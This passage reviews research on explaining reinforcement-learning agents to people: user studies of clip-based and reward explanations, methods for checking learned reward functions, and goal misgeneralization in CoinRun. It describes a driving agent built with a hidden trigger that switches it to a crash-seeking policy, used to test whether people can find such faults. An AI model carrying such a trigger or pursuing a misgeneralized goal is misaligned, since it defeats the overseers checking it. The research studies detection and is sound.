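If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid mud, mud must be at least as bad as two extra steps. If it then crosses a patch in four steps when the dry route would have taken eight, mud can be no worse than four extra steps. These two demonstrations put the penalty for mud between 2 and 4 points, and a third could narrow that range further. These inferences hold only if the taxi takes the best route. If a badly trained taxi went round the mud by mistake, the viewer would misjudge the penalty.

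Earlier studies had improved people's predictions by ordering demonstrations from easy to hard and by correcting wrong answers. Narayan borrowed another technique from mathematics teaching, the *erroneous example*, in which pupils explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution and then correct it. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of two robots, the taxi and one that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. In short tests during the lessons, one group only predicted the robot's route in a new setting, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because its penalty seemed smaller than that of two steps.

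Everyone took a final test right after the lessons, and 30 people returned for a second test one or two days later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right, how serious their mistakes were, how much they felt they had learned or how demanding they found the task. In the delayed test, the average number of correct answers rose in the two groups that had written explanations and fell in the group that had not. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59), and only 8 to 12 people per group returned. Narayan estimates from earlier research that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

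The written explanations support the assumption behind the method. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and they generally predicted the robots' routes better than the others did. Only two mainly copied what they had seen in the demonstrations.

### Letting people ask for the clips they want

The owner of the robot by the stairwell could solve the problem by asking to see what the robot does near stairs. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) is a system that takes such requests. It holds a library of recordings of the agent, and users specify in drop-down menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. With a motorway-driving agent, a user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with the agent behind another car throughout.

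The system turns the request into a formula in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time:

$$(\varphi_s\wedge\varphi_c)\wedge X(\varphi_c\;U\;\varphi_e)$$

In this example, φ<sub>s</sub> stands for "in lane 1", φ<sub>c</sub> for "behind a car" and φ<sub>e</sub> for "in lane 4". *X* means "from the next moment" and *U* means "until". The program reads forward through the recordings until it finds a place where a matching clip could end, then reads backward to find where that clip starts. The search takes about a fifth of a second on average. Users never see the formula. They make requests through menus, which allow 30,000 different requests for the motorway.

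Forty people with no training in logic took a multiple-choice test in which they matched requests to clips or to descriptions in words. They beat chance on all six questions and answered four of them correctly about 90% of the time. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring what the request said about the middle of the clip.

For a harder test, Amitai and colleagues built a faulty driving agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a different policy took over and tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched a sequence of up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Everyone first saw two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their system to check them. The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for a first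 answer that included it among several others, and 1 for a partly correct trigger.

The ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. By the end, four of the eight people with ASQ-IT had identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with HIGHLIGHTS. Three people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had the right answer and then abandoned it. They complained that they could not find the clips they needed to check their ideas, and that the clips often showed the moments just before a crash but not what caused it.

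This is encouraging, but 13 people are too few for firm conclusions. The HIGHLIGHTS group made better first guesses, so it had less room to improve. Its average may also have fallen partly because participants had to give a single trigger as their final answer, which made a score of 2 impossible. One of the researchers sat with every participant. The participants had studied AI, so the result may not apply to other users.

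ASQ-IT is limited too, because people have to suspect something before they can ask about it. An expert also has to put the relevant facts in the menus, and the recordings have to include the behaviour. If a request returns no clips, the agent may not have met that situation yet. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression, then using ASQ-IT to look into anything odd.

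### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people recognize an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward function:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
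- **Survive:** half a point for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because people who look for faults in real agents need to recognize irrational behaviour too.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose that agent's goal from the list of four. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

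Participants saw four types of explanation. The first was a video from the agent's training that began in a similar situation. The second described and charted the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, using temporal reward decomposition, which splits a value estimate by when each reward should arrive. The third was a sentence describing the agent's next action. The fourth was a heat map from SARFA, which highlights whatever most affects the chosen action in particular. After each type, participants rated from 1 to 5 their overall confidence and how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

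| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Confidence | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video from training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| SARFA heat map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 3.23 |
| *Random guessing* | *25%* | *about 5* | | |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. They worked best for the agent that hunted ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the ghost hunter. The agents' strategies overlap, since an agent heading for an energy pill also eats dots.

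Temporal reward decomposition did well on one goal, losing a life. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time, probably because that agent was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. Descriptions of the next action were useful mainly for the survival goal, where accuracy was 46.5%. That figure may be misleading, because people chose "survive" more often than any other answer whatever the agent was doing. With SARFA's heat maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues think the parts of the screen that matter to a network for a given goal differ from the parts people consider important.

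People's confidence poorly predicted their accuracy, except with the videos, where they were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With descriptions of the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. They also rated these descriptions almost as helpful as the videos. People were second most accurate with temporal reward decomposition but gave it the lowest score in every rating.

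Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing. Participants answered only four questions per explanation, so a single mistake changed their score a lot. The survey tested their understanding of the task at the start but did not check later whether they were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognize.

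The comparison also favours some methods over others, because SARFA and the next-action descriptions explain single decisions, and one move to the left is compatible with all four goals. Their low scores show that people should not use them to identify goals, but SARFA may still be useful for other tasks, as when its maps helped the chess players solve more puzzles. The success of the videos is hard to interpret because no group watched the agent play on from the same moment. We therefore can't tell whether a similar video from training explains anything that ordinary footage would not. The training video may also show a habit that the agent later lost.

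### Harder questions about priorities

Two other studies used agents with different reward functions but asked different questions. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people about four driving agents and 159 about three Pac-Man agents. Given two types of reward, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Some saw HIGHLIGHTS clips and some clips of randomly chosen moments. Others saw still images of the same moments with reward bars.

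Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped only in Pac-Man, possibly because the driving agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. All groups had difficulty when an agent valued two things similarly. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the share of people who ranked these correctly ranged from 18% with random clips to 55% with reward bars on HIGHLIGHTS moments. When a Pac-Man agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, no group did better than 31%, while guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time.

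*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses counterfactual images of the game screen. In one example, Pac-Man takes a roundabout route to a pill, and the image shows that it would have gone straight there if a ghost had not been in the way. Participants had to work out the strategies of three Pac-Man agents and choose the right agent for surviving or scoring points. These images helped people analyze strategies more than images from an earlier method did.

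According to Towers and colleagues, all three studies found poor objective performance despite high confidence. This summary fits the close calls in Septon and colleagues' study but understates how clearly the reward bars helped. The difference may lie in how directly the explanation answers the question, since people can almost read an agent's priorities off its reward bars.

### Why researchers should not rely on ratings

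Many researchers never test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and others of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies. Researchers who run user studies often ask participants how satisfied they are or how well they think they understand.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure their opinion of it but not whether it helps them do anything. Ratings may also depend heavily on who takes part and how researchers word the questions, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to decide what an explanation is for and who will use it, then measure whether it changes what those people can do. They still see a role for ratings, since people may not use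 an explanation they dislike.

The studies in this section suggest that people's confidence and satisfaction are poor measures of what they have learned. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people were better at telling the two more experienced agents apart with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but no more confident. Septon and colleagues' participants answered more accurately with reward bars than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but were no more satisfied. Narayan noticed in pilot sessions that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, explanations could get high ratings because they leave people's mistakes uncorrected.

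### Four tests of understanding

Objective tests also measure different things, and someone can pass one and fail another. For example, the designer of the can-collecting robot forgot to include a penalty for rescues. After watching it for a day, an office worker could correctly predict that it will search on a low battery, yet wrongly believe that its gauge is broken. A colleague could see that another robot is better because nobody has to carry it upstairs, without knowing what either robot is trying to do. Only someone who has identified the robot's goal will know that rescues don't lower its reward. To repair the robot, an engineer has to trace its flat batteries to the missing penalty.

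**Predicting the next action** is the easiest test to set up, because the agent's actual action is the correct answer. Gyevnar and Towers warn that the answer may be easy to guess, and that one action out of hundreds gives little information about a long plan. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's moves equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. In Anderson and colleagues' study, reward bars and saliency maps did not improve predictions overall either.

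**Identifying the goal** is closer to what an overseer needs to know about an agent that is supposed to serve human values. Researchers have to train several agents with different reward functions, and they can't test an explanation that gives the goal away. A caption naming the reward function would produce perfect scores even if its author had never looked inside the network. A high score therefore shows that people learned something true about the agent, but it is not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

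**Choosing the better agent** matches a decision that buyers and developers face. It requires less understanding, since viewers may decide from one clip of Pac-Man being eaten. That clip could be unrepresentative, and Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how often each situation occurs.

**Finding a fault** can be easy or very hard, depending on the fault. *GANterfactual-RL* describes an earlier experiment in which people used counterfactual images to spot a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon. The images changed other objects but left the cannon alone, so people could tell that the agent ignored it. The fault in Amitai and colleagues' driving agent was harder to find, because the agent drove normally until two conditions held at once. Half of the people who could ask for particular clips still failed to name both conditions.

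## Explaining a learned reward function to the person it should serve

People who watch clips of an agent have to guess its goal from its behaviour. Researchers can also try to show them the reward function itself. The can-collecting robot's owner could read its reward function because someone wrote it by hand. Many tasks are too hard to score by hand, so agents learn the reward function from people, often as a neural network that nobody can read. The person who taught the agent is usually the best judge of whether it learned the right reward function, but someone has to explain it to them first.

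### Many reward functions fit the same lessons

Agents can do inverse reinforcement learning too, by looking for a reward function that would make a person's demonstrations good choices. They can also learn from preferences, when a person compares two runs and says which is better. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, start from ranked pairs of runs. For any candidate reward function *R*, they calculate how likely the person would be to prefer run τ₁ to run τ₂:

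$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

Here *R*(τ) is the total reward for a run, and β sets how reliably the person prefers the run with more reward. If β is 1 and a candidate gives the two runs 3 points and 1 point, the chance that the person prefers the first run is 88%. A candidate becomes more probable when it gives a high chance to the rankings the person actually made.

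The difficulty is that very different candidates can do equally well. In Mahmud and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for a pedestrian crossing with dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own. At least four reward functions fit:

| What the reward for stopping covers | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
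|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Every object | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The drivers had the third in mind, but all four give the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded situation. The recordings therefore can't be used to tell them apart, and a car that learns the second may hit a stray dog. More recordings of the same kind won't help. When Mahmud and colleagues increased the number of ranked runs from 2 to 2,048, simple reward functions stopped improving after 128 and neural networks after 1,024.

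Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. But *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. So the agent has to rule out the candidates that would lead it to behave differently where that matters, but it doesn't have to recover the person's exact numbers.

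### Lessons in both directions

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, propose that the agent explain what it has inferred while the person is still teaching it. The car might show that it has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs. The person would notice that it hasn't learned to stop for dogs on their own, and would include one in the next lesson. Without the explanation, the person might keep demonstrating what the car has already learned. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) also argues for explanation on the grounds of efficiency. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, likewise have a robot infer its users' values and explain its decisions to them.

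This only works if people understand the explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many ways to present a reward function. They varied the number of features and measured people's understanding and workload. More features meant a higher workload and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well however many features there were, but complete or nearly complete information also meant more work. The next most effective form was an *abstraction*, which groups related features. For the car, the direct form might list separate penalties for hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist, a dog and a cat, while an abstraction might give one penalty for people and one for animals. When there were many features, people had a lower workload and gave better ratings with abstractions.

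In a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the 2023 paper, Sanneman (2023) reports that the choice of abstraction matters and has to suit the task and the user. Sanneman and Shah had grouped the features by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate the groups automatically by maximizing

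$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

where *X* is the features, *Y* the reward and *Z* the groups. The first term is how much the groups reveal about the reward, and the second is how much detail they keep about the features. A larger β gives fewer, broader groups. Suppose four equally common kinds of ground carry penalties of 1, 2, 9 and 10. Naming the exact kind takes two bits of information. Sorting them into "easy, about 1.5" and "hard, about 9.5" takes one bit, and every estimate is off by only half a point.

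They tested such groupings on people in a grid-navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples. Participants rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire. To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to rank the features by importance, then divided the number of pairwise rankings shared by the person and the reward function by the number that appeared in either. If the true order is pedestrian, dog, bag and someone answers pedestrian, bag, dog, they share two rankings out of four, which scores 0.5. Participants reported higher workload with more detailed groupings in both tasks, and scored lower on this test with less accurate groupings. A second test, based on the behaviour that the reward function would call for, showed the link with accuracy only in the navigation task, perhaps because the colour task had more complicated pictures.

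People who can rank the features may still be unable to foresee what an agent will learn from them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people had to pick the reward functions that would produce better policies. When they saw only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function was aligned, they succeeded 93% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, although only about 11 people took part, judging by the percentages. Several complained that they had to rely on intuition to interpret the reward functions.

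### Letting a person pass or fail the explanation

Mahmud and colleagues' system, REVEALE, uses explanations to correct the reward function as well as to check it:

1. The agent finds the most probable reward function, given the ranked runs.
2. A human tester picks situations from those runs and asks the agent to explain its reward in each.
3. The agent gives the reward and a *feature attribution*, a list of how much each feature contributed to it.
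4. The tester passes or fails the explanation.
5. After a fail, the tester can supply the correct attribution. If that is too hard, the agent explains a different reward function that also fits the data, and the tester picks the better explanation of the two.
6. The agent updates its probabilities to take account of the feedback and starts again, until it passes every test.

In the car example, the tester asks about a pedestrian with dogs. If the car has learned the second reward function in the table, the attribution gives the feature "dog" very little weight, and the tester fails it. The car then shows the attribution for "pedestrians or dogs", which the tester prefers. The tester doesn't have to think of a stray dog, because the recordings already contain a situation that reveals the mistake.

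How much a single answer reveals depends on the form of the reward function. Mahmud and colleagues' strongest proofs assume that it is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+w_2\phi_2(s)+\dots+w_n\phi_n(s)$$

One way to compute an attribution is to measure how much the reward changes when each feature φ changes slightly. For a linear reward function, these attributions are the weights *w*, so one correct attribution from the tester gives the agent the entire reward function. If the tester only chooses between pairs of random attributions, each choice removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices remove about 99%. This figure is only a guide because, as the paper acknowledges, real attributions aren't random. Neither result covers neural networks, whose attributions can change from one situation to the next.

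The system can still use neural networks, by training them to match both the ranked runs and the tester's feedback. Mahmud and colleagues tried linear reward functions in three small simulated tasks and neural networks in two. In each, the training runs contained a misleading pattern or left something out. In one task, for example, water was always in the same place during training and then moved. They computed a policy from each learned reward function and measured how much of the intended reward it earned in new settings. The table shows averages over 60 repetitions:

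| Task | Ranked runs only | With choices between attributions | With choices between saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

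Feedback on attributions brought the agent close to the best possible result in every task except route planning. In the task with dogs, the agent did much worse with feedback on saliency maps than with no feedback. These maps show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction, so an agent can learn that dogs matter without learning whether hitting one is good or bad. With four features, even a perfect saliency map leaves up to 16 possible combinations of plus and minus signs.

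The main weakness of these results is that they report no human testers. The proofs assume all feedback is correct, and the experiments used 64 choices per linear reward function and 256 per neural network. A person comparing 256 pairs of attributions would probably get tired and make mistakes.

### A driving test for values

Someone who buys a finished robot may only want to know whether it is acceptable. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that would settle this, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot's policy π′ aligned to within ε if

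$$V^{*}_{R}(s)-V^{\pi'}_{R}(s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where *R* is the person's reward function. The first term is the most reward that any policy could expect from that state, and the second is what the robot's policy can expect. At ε = 0, the robot does as well as possible from every starting point.

A test can be much shorter than a full list of the robot's rewards. Suppose a person thinks that driving a taxi through mud is as bad as 3.5 extra steps, and no route in town crosses more than one patch. The tester asks whether the robot would rather go through mud or take three extra steps, and asks the same about four. An aligned robot avoids the mud in the first case and crosses it in the second. If *c* is the robot's penalty for a step and *m* its penalty for mud, these answers mean that 3*c* < *m* < 4*c*. Any robot that meets this condition will choose the same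 routes as the person, whether its penalty for mud is 3.1 steps or 3.9.

Brown and colleagues prove that efficient tests of this kind exist if the tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, its rewards in particular states, its value estimates or its preferences between runs. Watching the robot's actions is not enough to prove exact alignment in a given environment, but if the tester can design the environments, observing the robot's policy in two of them can be enough to verify alignment in an infinite family of others.

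The proofs for these questions depend on two strong assumptions. The robot's reward function must be a weighted sum of features that the person also uses, and the robot must be *rational*, meaning it always takes the best action according to that reward function. Brown and colleagues use "values" to mean a reward function, not human values, so a robot that passes is aligned only with the tester's reward function. Mahmud and colleagues note that a test like this can find a misaligned reward function but can't repair it.

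### What would the car have earned by swerving?

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses counterfactual explanations to show what a reward function favours. In one example, a car drives straight and gets a reward of 4. The explanation shows a second path from the same starting point, on which the car swerves towards the other lane and gets 2. Someone who saw only the first path would learn little from its reward, but comparing the two suggests that the reward function penalizes swerving.

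A program searches for pairs of paths that score well on six criteria. The two rewards should differ clearly, while the paths should be similar, short and realistic. The comparison should start at a moment when the agent strongly favours some actions over others, and each new pair should add something to the earlier ones. These criteria can conflict, so the program weights the six scores and adds them up.

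Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. The reward function came from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. The network learned from pairs of paths with their rewards, then predicted the rewards for new paths. The explanations improved its predictions, including for unfamiliar kinds of path, but the network never reproduced the reward function perfectly. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), a longer account of the work, reports that a clear difference between the two rewards contributed most to making a pair informative.

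The rewards in each pair come directly from the reward function, so they are accurate, but the viewer may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The car that swerved also came closer to the other lane, and one pair of paths can't show which of these lowered its reward by 2 points. An agent that learns from demonstrations faces the same ambiguity. The viewer needs more pairs to resolve it, but few people would compare a thousand pairs, as a neural network can.

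### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which is usually another language model adapted to output a score. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores guide the training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to find out what such a model has learned to reward. It divides the features of the training data into *target features*, which reflect the values developers want, and *spoiler features*, which they don't want to influence the score. It measures the "imprint" of each feature on the reward model, along with the model's resistance and robustness.

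Suppose people tended to choose helpful answers, which also tended to be long. The reward model might learn to reward length, as the car might learn to stop only for pedestrians with dogs. Developers could notice this from a large imprint for length before they trained a language model to give long-winded answers. An imprint describes the scores across a dataset, whereas a REVEALE attribution concerns one situation. But researchers still have to choose which features to look for, and a feature could get credit for the effect of another that usually accompanies it.

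### When person and agent use different concepts

A feature attribution can only include features that the agent has. The car in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment had separate features for a human, a dog, and a human with a dog, so the tester could see which one it was using. If its only feature had been "living thing", the tester could not have learned from any explanation whether dogs counted separately from people.

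The mismatch can also distort what the agent learns. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* argues that people act on a simplified picture of their situation, and that an agent which ignores this can badly misjudge their values. If a man walks the long way round because he hasn't noticed a gate, an agent that assumes he saw it may conclude that he dislikes gates. In a simple grid, agents that inferred both the person's picture and the reward function outperformed those that inferred only the latter. Human participants in an experiment also took the other party's picture into account when they inferred its rewards.

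*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household robot whose owner asks for tea and suggests that it fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make the tea. The owner doesn't know that the robot can't climb. If the robot uses the nearest leaves instead, it will do what the owner asked for but make bad tea. It does better to work out what the owner expected the plan to achieve, then find out whether the good leaves or the use of the ladder mattered to the owner. The paper notes that a person and a robot can differ in what they know, how well they reason and what vocabulary they use. Its method deals with false beliefs about the robot but assumes a shared vocabulary, as research in this area commonly does.

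This is a serious objection to the methods above, because a tester who misreads a feature's name may approve the wrong reward function. The tester and the agent would appear to agree, so neither would have reason to ask another question.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect explanation of the reward function can leave people with a false idea of what the agent will do, because the policy may have learned something else that earned the same score during training.

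The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

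The CoinRun reward function was correct and easy to understand. Telling the agent's owner that "it gets 10 points for the coin and nothing else" would have described the reward accurately but misled the owner about the policy. The agent scored poorly when it misbehaved, unlike the can-collecting robot with no rescue penalty.

An explanation of the agent's value estimates would also have been misleading. These came from a separate *critic*, which helped to train the policy but did not choose the actions. Using 950 images, the researchers found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the end wall passable. If the policy had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest, but it ran straight through all 114 times. The reward therefore depended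 on the coin and the critic's estimate on the end wall, while the policy moved right regardless of either.

The same problem appeared in other games. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect far more than it could use.

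More varied training helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. But developers have to know which pattern to break, and they may not have noticed that the coin was always on the right.

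Other researchers have changed the training method. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent, while a new agent called ACE got it in 71.7%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to reduce their *regret*, the gap between the reward they get and the most they could have got, in the levels where it is largest. If the coin moves in one training level out of 10,000, an agent that ignores it loses little average reward but has large regret in that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods were more robust than those trained with standard methods but still sometimes misgeneralized,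 because current regret-based methods don't always achieve that minimum.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them first on one target object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. When they gave each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

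These preferences depended on more than the latest reward function. Agents often continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second, and swapping the order of the two could significantly change what they preferred. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas an agent trained to reach a yellow line in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow line does not determine whether it should favour shape or colour when the only choices are a yellow gem and a red line.

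Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and the model worked for kinds of training that were not used to build it. If such models work for larger agents, developers could use them to decide which new situations to test. For now, the evidence comes from small mazes. An overseer who has approved a reward function still needs to test the policy in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions.

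## Giving an agent's reasons in terms of human values

Someone who tests a policy in a new situation may still want to know what purpose its choice served. People usually explain a choice's purpose by naming something they care about, such as safety, comfort or money, rather than a number of points. A *value-aware explanation* names the human values that favoured an agent's chosen action and the ones the agent traded away. Such explanations are easiest to produce for agents whose programmers wrote the reasons in by hand.

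### Agents with reasons written in

A *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Its programmers write the plans in advance and state the conditions each one requires, so software can look up the reasons for an action.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues wanted these agents to explain themselves as people do. They drew on research by Bertram Malle, who distinguishes three kinds of reason people give for their actions: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. "I wanted coffee" is a desire, "I had money" is a belief, and "I prefer good coffee to bad" is a valuing.

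Their example is an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The options form a *goal-plan tree*, with the main goal at the top, the ways to achieve it below, and single actions at the bottom:

- **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee, which is free but bad. It can use its own card or a colleague's.
- **Office coffee**, if a colleague called Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, takes a pod and makes the coffee, which is free and good.
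- **Shop coffee**, if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee, which is very good but expensive.

### Six reasons or two

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, sets out rules for turning such a tree into an explanation. Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the program starts from that action, works its way up the tree and collects six factors:

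1. The agent wanted kitchen coffee (a desire).
2. It had its own card (a belief).
3. A staff card was available (a belief).
4. Ann was not in her office (a belief, which rules out office coffee).
5. It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's (a valuing).
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee (a valuing).

The list leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, because wanting kitchen coffee already implies it. The rules also leave out any condition that an earlier step created. An agent that buys coffee at the shop doesn't give "I was at the shop" as a reason, since it went there to buy coffee.

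The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" includes only factors 2 and 5. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen can't explain the choice of card. The program finds the point in the tree where the two paths separate and drops the reasons that belong above it. How many it drops depends on the alternative. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" includes all six factors, because those paths separate at the top of the tree. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

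The beliefs and desires in these explanations come from the agent's own records, but in the 2026 version the program infers the valuings from the agent's choice. If an option was open and the agent didn't take it, the program reports that the agent preferred the option it took. This can be wrong. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues point out in *No Pizza for You* that programmers often settle such choices by the order in which they list the plans in a file. The program could then report that an agent preferred kitchen coffee when it tried the kitchen only because that plan came first. Winikoff's trees have a separate label for options that the agent tries in a fixed order, and the program reports no valuings for those. The explanation is accurate only if whoever drew the tree used the right label.

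Winikoff and colleagues give the program the quality, price and distance of each coffee, along with how important each attribute is. The agent can then explain that it chose the shop because quality matters most and the shop has the best coffee. If it chose the kitchen, it can explain that the coffee there is worse but was cheaper and closer.

Cranefield and colleagues use values to make the choice itself. Their example is a care robot that picks a meal by adding up how far each option serves its user's values, weighted by their current importance. They calculate the importance of a value *v* for a goal *g* as

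$$CI(v)=\mathrm{sal}(v,g)\times f\big(T(v)-S(v)\big)$$

where *sal* is how much the value matters for that goal, *T* is a target level of satisfaction, *S* is the present level, and *f* is a function the designer chooses. The present level falls over time if nothing happens to satisfy the value.

Suppose, to simplify, that pizza adds 20 to enjoyment and subtracts 5 from health, while a frozen meal adds 10 to each. If both values have an importance of 1, the frozen meal scores 20 and pizza scores 15. After a week of healthy eating, the importance of health might fall to 0.5, and pizza would then score 17.5 to the frozen meal's 15. "You enjoy pizza" is true both before and after that week, so a good explanation for choosing pizza also has to mention the healthy eating. This robot uses its values to choose, so it has real valuings to report.

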